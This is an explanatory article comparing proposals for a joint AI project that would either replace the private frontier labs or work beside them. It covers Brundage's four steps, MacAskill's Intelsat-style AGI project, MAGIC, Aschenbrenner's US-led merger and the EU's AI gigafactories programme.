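# Should a joint AI project replace the private frontier labs or work alongside them?

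## What is a joint AI project, and what does it mean to consolidate or to complement?

In a joint AI project, several companies, several governments, or both agree to pool their resources, mainly money, computing power and skilled staff, to develop artificial intelligence. At present, a handful of competing companies build the most capable AI models, each with its own resources. Over the past decade, researchers, think tanks and politicians have proposed many kinds of joint project, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and still run together. The proposals differ on whether the project should take over the leading companies' work or do its own work beside them, and a proposal's name rarely shows which is meant.

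### What the frontier labs do

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached and sells access to them. Engineers first collect a large amount of text, code and images. The model learns general abilities from this data during pre-training, the first and usually large stage of training. Further training makes it better at following instructions and at particular tasks, such as writing software. Testers then check it for errors and dangerous abilities before the company offers it to customers. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

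Every stage needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) points out that frontier training depends on very large, costly infrastructure and a steady supply of advanced chips, and that so few firms can afford it that governments could concentrate on some 5 to 10 companies. *EU needs a CERN moment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of building a new world-class developer at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about a third of the seven-year budget of the EU's main research fund. In late 2024 the centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading firms by 2026 would take about 200,000 advanced chips. The centre wants Europe to build such a developer, and its chip figure was a forecast in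 a fast-changing field, so these numbers are better read as orders of magnitude than as a budget. A developer also needs skilled people. The leading labs keep dense clusters of elite researchers next to their computing infrastructure, and the centre's *Raise the bar* proposes copying this pattern.

The group of frontier labs changes quickly. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI as the leading labs, with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI closing in on them. The French company Mistral is harder to classify. In October 2026, CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* said Mistral was widely seen as Europe's best chance of catching up with American and Chinese competitors, which implies that it is behind them. Mistral says its newest model can challenge its rivals.

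### What makes a project joint

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a blog post he wrote after leaving OpenAI, defines a CERN for AI as the pooling of many countries' and companies' resources in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites. Its purpose is to make the technology secure, safe and useful to the whole world. A joint AI project more generally requires only that several parties pool resources to develop AI, and it need not be international or civilian.

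Unlike a shared regulator, a joint project develops AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by the labs, that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Under that plan, as TechCentral describes it, the labs would pool money only to inspect models that each had built alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for international bodies, likewise lists joint research as one of seven institutional models, separate from enforcing standards and distributing benefits.

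A joint AI project need not work at the frontier, either. CERN itself plans to build a model called Flare with Mistral, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Flare is meant to replace some of the specialised algorithms that physicists now use to reconstruct and identify particles, CNA reports. This project is almost unrelated to what people mean by a "CERN for AI", even though CERN is running it jointly with an AI company.

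### Consolidation as a separate choice

Brundage lists nine matters that his definition of the project leaves open. They include its goals, which countries take part, what companies would get for joining, whether it is a government agency or a non-profit, whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing industry, and who may commercialise the results. Another is how far the project consolidates AI development or serves "as a complement to what already exists".

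A joint project consolidates if it takes over frontier development, so that the separate labs stop competing at the frontier, and complements if it runs beside labs that go on competing. The other items on Brundage's list do not determine which of these a project does. One government could merge all the labs on its territory or set up a public lab next to them, and a coalition of twenty governments would face the same choice. A military project would not have to consolidate either, since a defence ministry could train its own models while OpenAI and Anthropic carry on as before. Brundage prefers a civilian project, though he calls military use one of the things he is most unsure about and considers allowing defensive military work. He could change his mind on that and still want the frontier efforts merged.

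Consolidation is easily confused with nationalisation, which means that a government takes ownership or control of companies. A government can nationalise frontier labs without consolidating them. For example, it could buy controlling stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, leave each with its own managers, chips and customers, and tell all three to keep competing with one another.

A milder version of this is already under discussion. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and that India's government could take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI. He recommends that states hold such shares in a separate public fund, with capped or suspended voting rights and no power to protect a company from its competitors. Kalash counts subsidies and export controls as "nationalization",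 and in that sense he thinks it has already begun. A 5 per cent holding without votes would not be nationalisation in the stricter sense of ownership or control, and the firms would remain rivals.

Conversely, three private labs could, at least in theory, put their frontier training into a joint venture without selling any shares to the state. Brundage, who says he is not a lawyer, suspects that at least some of what he proposes would need special government permission under competition law. A private merger also could not forbid a fourth company from entering. The two choices are therefore separate but not fully independent, because closing the frontier to newcomers takes state power even if the project is private.

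### The three options

Partial consolidation falls between full consolidation and a project that leaves the labs as they are. The joint project takes over one stage or one kind of frontier work, and competing firms do the rest.

| | Consolidated project | Complementary project | Partial consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train frontier models? | Only the project | Private labs, and the project too if that is its purpose | Only the project for the stage or kind of work it takes over; competing firms for the rest |
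| Who sells them? | The project, or firms it licenses | Each lab sells its own; the project may sell, share or withhold what it makes | Competing firms for their own work; for the project's part, it depends on the design |
| What happens to existing firms? | They stop competing at the frontier, but may join the project, supply it or sell less capable models | They carry on, with a new partner or rival | They give up one part of frontier work and compete on what remains |

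In its strictest form, the first option means a single research body and a ban on competitors. *We can prevent AI disaster*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes such a body, called MAGIC, and a worldwide moratorium on anyone else creating AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Brundage's version is looser. He argues for merging frontier efforts into one project, but does not imagine it "trying to entirely replace existing institutions like private companies". His project would deal only with the most capable systems, not smaller models, and would leave chip-making to private firms if it had no hope of doing better. A project is consolidated if the labs no longer compete to build the most capable model. By this definition, OpenAI could be replaced and still survive as a company with offices and customers.

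Complementary projects vary more. One might train large models of its own, as the European institute in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would, or it might never train one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an "AI Safety Project" that would bring researchers together to study how to make advanced models safe. It raises two main concerns about the project, which might not get adequate access to models and might not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the frontier labs. Both concerns apply only if the labs still exist and have the best models.

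Partial consolidation is easiest to picture as a division by stage, in which one project does the pre-training and competing firms train the resulting model further for their own customers and sell the products. A division by type would instead reserve one especially dangerous type of system for the project and let private firms build everything else.

A project can also move from one column of the table to another. Belfield sets out five phases for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies: agreeing on a pilot, running it, gradually increasing investment, merging in the remaining projects, and finally making agreements with adversaries. The partnership would be complementary for the first three phases and consolidate in the fourth, so someone could support the pilot but oppose the merger.

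The order of Belfield's last two phases also shows that consolidation always has a boundary. If the United States merged its labs, it would have a single frontier developer, but China's DeepSeek and Zhipu AI would continue as before. The project would be consolidated within the United States but still be one of several competitors internationally.

### The label "CERN for AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a joint AI project at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the GCSP, a security-policy centre there. In its summary of the debate, the centre asks whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research, and whether it would be one facility, a network or a fund. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) still found "numerous overlapping and competing descriptions"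 and sorted them into five concepts.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", according to an author's reply in the comments under *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The author says he wrote the reply with the help of the AI model Claude. By his account, the catalogue contains four different meanings of the label: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

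The first three meanings all describe complementary projects. A counterweight requires other labs to balance, a testing institute needs models built by others, and European compute would serve firms that continue to compete. Only the fourth could be a consolidated project, and its description does not say whether other developers may continue. One person campaigning for a CERN for AI may therefore want to end competition between the labs, while another wants to add a competitor.

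The label "CERN for AI" has been applied to different plans. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses it for an international project that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success, she was announcing money for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that a Commission spokeswoman later told the news site the reference to CERN was symbolic. The Commission's critics say that its plans do not resemble CERN at all. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* cites a confederation of European AI laboratories' list of what made CERN succeed, including an international treaty, independence from industry and purely public funding.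 Yet a project could meet all three conditions and still let OpenAI and Anthropic carry on as before. The original CERN is of limited help in deciding whether a joint project should replace private labs, because there was no commercial particle-physics industry to absorb when European governments founded it.

The LessWrong post criticizes two different versions of a CERN for AI. It argues that the politically realistic version, a new lab, would trail the leaders and do little for safety, and that the version that would help, a pause in development combined with a merger of all the companies, is probably unrealistic. Either claim may be wrong, but because they concern different projects, evidence for or against one is of little use in judging the other.

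### What depends on the choice

The case for consolidation starts with the race between AI developers. Competitors may cut back on safety to move faster than one another (a "race to the bottom"), though they may also improve it to help their reputation or sales (a "race to the top"). Brundage argues that one project far ahead of the rest could take more time over safety when it needed to. How much time it would have depends on its lead over the next developer, and therefore on which developers stay outside the project.

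A merged project could put the best safety and security engineers to work on the same model. Today each of them works for one company, which may not be the one with the most capable system. The merger would also make a single organisation responsible for protecting the most valuable weights in the world. It could slow the development of more capable models by ending the competition that gives labs a reason to hurry, or speed it up by pooling compute and trade secrets. Brundage expects pooling to speed up development once his project turns to building capability.

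If only one organisation has frontier models, it controls who may use them and on what terms. Brundage concedes that a badly designed project could concentrate power even more than he already expects AI to. He hopes to keep the models in one place while spreading authority over them among many governments and the public. A complementary project would not depend on that arrangement working, because a customer or country it turned away could still go to another lab. But those other labs would also still be racing.

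## How would a joint project replace the private labs?

To replace the private labs, a joint project would need their researchers, their chips and the methods they keep secret from one another. It would also need either a way to stop everyone else from training frontier models or a lead so large that rivals' attempts would not matter. Most proposals discuss pooling resources at length, but they disagree much more about how to deal with rivals.

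Nearly all of them are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people.

### Brundage's four steps

Brundage favors a gradual merger, in which a small but growing coalition of companies and countries would cooperate first on security, then on safety, and only then on making AI more capable. He worries that if they pooled their best methods immediately, reckless outsiders would steal the results.

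The first step is joint work on secure chips and data centres. Brundage writes that the only secure AI data centres today are small. Companies and governments would research chips that are harder to smuggle or tamper with, and then build large, well-guarded data centres to hold them. The goal is to reach the top level of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. The labs would still be separate at this stage. Brundage suggests, for example, a joint venture in which companies share government-provided power and physical security but keep their own chips. He would also try dividing technical secrets among the staff, so that a single defector could not give them all to an outside project.

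The second step is cooperation on safety. Labs would attack one another's models to find faults, which competitors now get little chance to do before release, and would use large numbers of AI systems for safety research. Outside scientists would get secure access to the most advanced models to study how they work inside. The members would combine their separate policies for scaling up safely into one, with public discussion of how much risk is acceptable, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the next tier of capability. Under these first two steps, a lab could still train better models on its own. But Brundage expects "some soft pressure to consolidate", because some teams and designs will hold up better than others once everyone checks everyone's work.

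The merger happens in the third step. Members move compute, engineers and previously secret methods into one or a few systems, then scale them up well beyond human ability, with rigorous tests at agreed milestones. He calls this the most dangerous step if the members are careless, but thinks even a fairly reckless version may be safer than letting the labs continue as they are.

In the fourth step, the project distributes what it has built. People might get limited remote access to the strongest model and freer access to weaker ones. These could include distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large one. The project might publish the weights of some of them. Brundage has not settled who may sell the results, so it is hard to tell how much business a lab would give up by joining.

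His reasons for this are partly moral. Superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so he thinks everyone should share in the benefits, and he does not want the most dangerous systems to come from a company seeking profit or a government pursuing its own interests. The United States would ideally lead from the start, with its closest intelligence allies and the main chip-supplying countries joining early. He hopes every country, including China, will eventually take part. Members would raise their contributions gradually, and he leaves most of the voting rules open.

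This merger is in tension with Brundage's assurance that the project would not entirely replace private companies. The labs could survive by selling weaker models and applications, but a large part of a frontier lab's value comes from having the most capable model, and the third step takes that away. At one point he suggests that the project might be an umbrella organisation for companies and governments that buy their own chips. If each firm in it kept training its own best model, that would be a different plan, and it would fit his argument less well because the firms could still race one another.

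Under Brundage's proposal, a country outside the coalition might at first remain free under international law to develop frontier AI. Members would continue to monitor it through surveillance and espionage. Brundage hopes the coalition would stay ahead because it would have more talent and take in research from everywhere while letting little of its own out. Competing with the coalition might later become illegal, but he does not say when that should happen or who would decide.

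### Intelsat, a shared monopoly

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues that most of the gains come from the project having a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The monopoly could be *de jure*, if the law forbids anyone else to compete, or *de facto*, if nobody else can keep up. He wants it mainly for the period of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at that point could be hugely valuable.

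His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Around 1960 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, which would probably have served only rich countries. American officials wanted one that reached poorer countries too, partly to win them over from the Soviets. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT as a private company, though the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries created Intelsat and made COMSAT its manager.

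Members put in capital, paid for the capacity they used and received a return on their investment. Votes depended on use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

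COMSAT awarded competitive contracts to other companies to develop the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The monopoly rested largely on the members' commitment to a single global system, which they loosened when they replaced the interim terms of 1964 with permanent ones. The new terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, began to move management away from COMSAT and created a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat then had to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it lost ordinary voice traffic to fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged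 much more. By then the Cold War was over and the rich members no longer saw much reason to support it. They privatised it in 2001.

MacAskill and Hadshar take early Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. It is much weaker evidence that they could take such a technology away from companies already selling it. Intelsat started before AT&T had built its satellite network, and the US government controlled all the country's launch rockets, so AT&T would have needed its help to launch a rival network. The closest equivalent to those rockets in AI is probably advanced chips, but Forethought notes that private owners hold almost all of them.

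### MacAskill's project for AGI

The founding members of MacAskill's project would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan also does, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would buy shares in the project and vote in proportion to them.

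| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which lab gets the work or when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. Limiting their influence to those decisions would make the project easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

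Without the founders' agreement, the allies might have no check on major decisions. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and their non-voting shares did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares. That is 67.5 per cent, enough to win a two-thirds vote without any allies. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* keeps the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' agreement. This is probably an oversight, and MacAskill expects many of the document's specifics to be wrong.

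The project would hire one or more of the labs, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than merge them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. The project would own the resulting models, so a lab that won the contract would no longer own the best model it built. The other labs would have to stop developing frontier models, because members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project.

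The draft treaty would limit training to 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic in a computation). A member could still train a model above this limit if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research, so in practice the ban might cover only selected capabilities. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would receive a share of its profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

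MacAskill also tries to protect the project against its largest member, because he fears that the United States might otherwise create AGI and then seize the data centres. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He admits that the United States may not accept the kill switches.

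Like Intelsat's first agreements, these terms would be interim, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill needs the monopoly mainly for the intelligence explosion, so Intelsat's slow decline is a weak objection to the plan. The promise to renegotiate is a bigger problem. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to trade later influence for a quick agreement and early control. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

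MacAskill is unsure whether an international project is a good idea. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now puts more weight on the possibilities that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

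### One facility and a ban everywhere else

The strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would house a single research body in one highly secure facility and ban competitors worldwide. It suggests limiting everyone else's training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty. Governments that signed up would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would check on one another's enforcement. Later they would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

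The compute limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC should lower the limit as this happens, though they admit that a compute limit may eventually stop working. The ban would gradually extend from a handful of large companies to smaller developers who are harder to find.

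Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly first because they distrust tests on finished models. A system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it. But inspectors stationed in several labs could do that too. The argument for a single facility also depends on their claim that safer designs will probably be less capable for a given amount of compute, at least at first, so unsafe ones will win as long as developers compete. MAGIC, their proposed joint project, would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. It would increase their abilities slowly if it succeeded, and stop and wait for new research if it failed.

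Under this plan, governments would outlaw the frontier part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business rather than take over the companies, and MAGIC would try to hire the best researchers by offering them resources they could not get anywhere else. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal. Researchers who joined MAGIC would face prison if they leaked secrets, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss compensation for the labs or give voting rules for the member countries, and they explicitly set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might ban large training runs at home first and turn those bans into a treaty later.

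They also concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, because a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. That is close to the current number of frontier labs, but these labs would answer to one institution and have no reason to beat each other to market.

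*Taking control* (2023) restates the plan with a global cap on compute and makes MAGIC responsible for preventing other actors from illegally developing advanced AI, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states. This change matters because the organisation with the most powerful AI would also police its potential competitors.

### A merger led by Washington

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalisation. The labs, the big cloud companies and the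 government might form a joint venture, and he expects a relationship like the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin does not fit a merger very well, because they are separate companies that often compete for the same contracts. If the labs had a similar relationship with the government, they could stay rivals. Aschenbrenner gives his reasons for merging them elsewhere in the chapter. He wants to put the best scientists and every available chip into one effort, and he fears that competing labs would rush through an intelligence explosion when they ought to slow down.

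He also wants the government in charge because he thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, and he says this alone makes a government project necessary. Nor does he want a chief executive to have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon ever built. He hopes for a close, American-led alliance of democracies that would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. The alliance would enforce this if necessary.

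Private companies would return to civilian work once the worst danger had passed. He notes that Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. So the labs would stop leading AI development for a time, but might later make a lot of money from what the project had built.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. Yet he also calls it "the only sane" option, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is closer to the descriptive approach. It considers a scenario in which the US government has centralised AGI development under its direct control, a tighter arrangement than a joint venture, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks.

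The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar-sounding proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which is only advice to Congress.

In its recommendation, the Commission asks Congress for the power and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks for a "DX rating" for the AI supply chain, the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. It does not propose a merger, a single lab or a ban on private frontier training. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, wrote that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategies. A programme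 like this could fund OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave them competing, with more money and better access to chips. It would be a joint project only in a very loose sense, and its stated purpose is the race with China.

Others have used the Manhattan Project label just as loosely. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, share the Commission's goal of American leadership but think the Manhattan Project was too narrowly focused to copy. They prefer the Apollo moon programme, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society.

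### What the Manhattan Project merged

The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, put research groups from several American universities under a single military command. Britain and the United States also pooled their resources for nuclear weapons through the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact between Churchill and Roosevelt. Hausenloy and colleagues note that about 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, yet the military kept its nature secret.

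The Manhattan Project used private companies without merging them. The government hired DuPont to build and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide to run uranium plants at Oak Ridge. These firms kept their ordinary businesses. The project also worked on plutonium and several ways of enriching uranium at the same time, because nobody knew which would succeed. A merged AI project could likewise keep several research teams with different methods.

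The Manhattan Project was also slow to begin. According to Aschenbrenner, Einstein warned Roosevelt by letter in 1939, but the official committee that followed achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. The United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941.

The American nuclear programme is a weak precedent for absorbing the AI labs. In 1941 no company was selling atomic bombs or nuclear power. The government was the only customer for the bomb, and it could start an industry from nothing because there were no competing bomb-makers to buy out or shut down. Private nuclear power came later, whereas AI, as Brundage puts it, was "born" private. Even Aschenbrenner's project would leave far more in private hands than the American nuclear programme does. He points out that companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess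 a finished one.

The labs also have millions of users. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares to giving the public a powerful system that anyone can use and improve. A government that absorbed the labs would have to settle with their investors and decide whether to keep serving their customers, neither of which General Leslie Groves had to do when he ran the Manhattan Project.

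## How would a joint project work alongside the labs, or take over only part of their work?

A project that leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors in business does not have to buy out their investors or look after their customers. But it needs a workable relationship with the labs, and what that involves depends on its role. It could build its own frontier models and compete with the labs for researchers. It could study the labs' models, which would require their cooperation. Or it could run data centres that anyone may use, perhaps with the labs among its customers. By late 2026 the EU had chosen to run data centres.

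### What CERN itself does

CERN's main job, according to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has been to supply machines that are too expensive for any one country. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European confederation of AI laboratories CAIRNE, recount that many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States after the Second World War, and no European country could rival American or Soviet science alone. Twelve countries responded by signing a treaty to pool their resources. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build CERN's best-known particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade. Many researchers work at CERN for a limited time and then go home. Each member state sends one government delegate and one scientific delegate to the governing council, and has a single vote.

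CERN had no private industry to replace because no company was trying to sell the kind of knowledge CERN produces, such as the confirmation that the Higgs boson exists. So it never had to match the salaries of a private laboratory doing the same physics, or ask one for permission to use its machines. A CERN for AI would probably have to match private labs' salaries, ask to use their machines, or both.

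### A public rival in Europe

The Centre for Future Generations published its design for a European laboratory in early 2025. The laboratory should help European companies from the start and eventually be able to build models as advanced as any in the world. Its mission would be to develop "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. Some programmes would do basic research into how models work and how to make them reliable, and others would use the results to train large models. The rest would work on hardware or on applications such as cybersecurity and managing electricity grids. The centre would reserve at least a quarter of the staff and computing budget for basic research, because it expects that work with faster results would otherwise crowd this research out.

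The centre would borrow much of its organisation from ARPA, the American defence research agency. A programme director would spend three months refining and defending a plan, and then have five to seven years and a lot of freedom to award grants and choose partners. The centre would be satisfied if only about one programme in ten met its goal. Much of the work would take place in universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams would handle research that others could misuse, often at a secure site. They would also handle projects that need people to work closely together for years, such as training large models. These teams would be the part of the centre most like a frontier lab.

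The laboratory would only gradually come to compete directly with the private labs. At first it would publish its models for anyone to use, which would help small companies that could not train their own. Once its models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to vetted firms, and they would build and sell the products. It would run the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

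It is unclear how much the centre wants the laboratory to compete with private companies. One of its tests for a new programme is that industry and universities would be unlikely to do the work otherwise. Several companies already train large general-purpose models, so the laboratory could justify training another only if it differed in some way, such as by being more reliable. That is a reasonable aim, but a laboratory that followed this test strictly might never try to overtake the companies.

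Governments would control the laboratory through a board of national representatives. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no executive power. The centre wants the UK, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, alongside countries from the EU and the European Economic Area. Partial members would pay less and not see the most sensitive work.

The centre recommends setting the project up as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can take money from the EU, governments and companies, and can sell what it develops. It is also much quicker to create than a treaty organisation like CERN. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputing programme, began work ten months after it was proposed.

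EuroHPC is also a warning, because it has struggled to hire. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC added only 21 staff in 2023, for a total of 36, partly because it could not find enough rare specialists. The centre blames unclear lines of responsibility and restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself. A new undertaking could avoid those mistakes, but it would be recruiting from companies that pay far more than most public bodies.

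The centre estimates that the first three years would cost €30 billion to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. This leaves €5 billion to €10 billion for salaries, grants and everything else. Most of the money would have to come up front from the EU, member governments and private partners, since income from licences and renting out spare computing power is hard to predict. AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would need a second large round of funding soon after the first ran out. The estimate is from 2024 and may now be too low, given that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

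The Centre for Future Generations argues that a newcomer with less money could still catch up, citing DeepSeek, which did well with relatively few resources. The centre thinks progress has come to depend less on pre-training with ever more human data, and much more on later training and the computing power a model uses while answering. If so, a late start in pre-training matters less than it used to. But Europe might still fail to keep up, because richer labs can also spend more on the newer methods.

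### What the EU is building instead

The EU has started to spend comparable sums on computing sites rather than a laboratory. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a call for consortia to build and run the "AI gigafactories" that von der Leyen had announced the year before. EuroHPC and some of its member states will buy computing time at these sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion for as many as seven sites and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, as ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports. Eighteen countries, including France and Germany, have agreed to buy time jointly, according to Verdict.

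The €30 billion total is close to what the Centre for Future Generations asked for, and the EU is using the legal form the Centre recommended. But companies will own and run most of what the money buys. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says EuroHPC will pay 17 per cent of the capital cost, the participating countries another 17 per cent, and the consortium the remaining 66 per cent plus all the running costs. A country can meet its share by promising to use part of the capacity. He thinks this looks more like a public subsidy for private business than a traditional EU research facility.

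Start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities will be able to train and run models at the gigafactories. The programme has no joint model or joint research staff. A developer such as Mistral could use the sites to compete with OpenAI, so the programme is more likely to strengthen a private lab than to replace one.

The gigafactories are much bigger than the EU's earlier "AI Factories", of which it had chosen 19 by October 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). According to the Centre for Future Generations, computing investment at one AI Factory was limited to €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at a time when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. Slides from EU Space (2026) put the cost of each gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion and its power supply at 100 to 250 megawatts. According to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with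 €30 billion investment*, each must start with up to twice as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, and later reach at least four times that level. Even so, the money will be spread over several sites and many users, so no single European developer will have €25 billion worth of data centres for its own training runs, whereas the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would.

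No gigafactory exists yet either. The call was due to close on 12 November 2026, with decisions by early 2027 and construction starting that year, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline on 5 November, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, so the decisions may well slip too. Operators have up to 18 months after signing to begin work, so if they sign in mid-2027, some sites may not open until the end of 2028.

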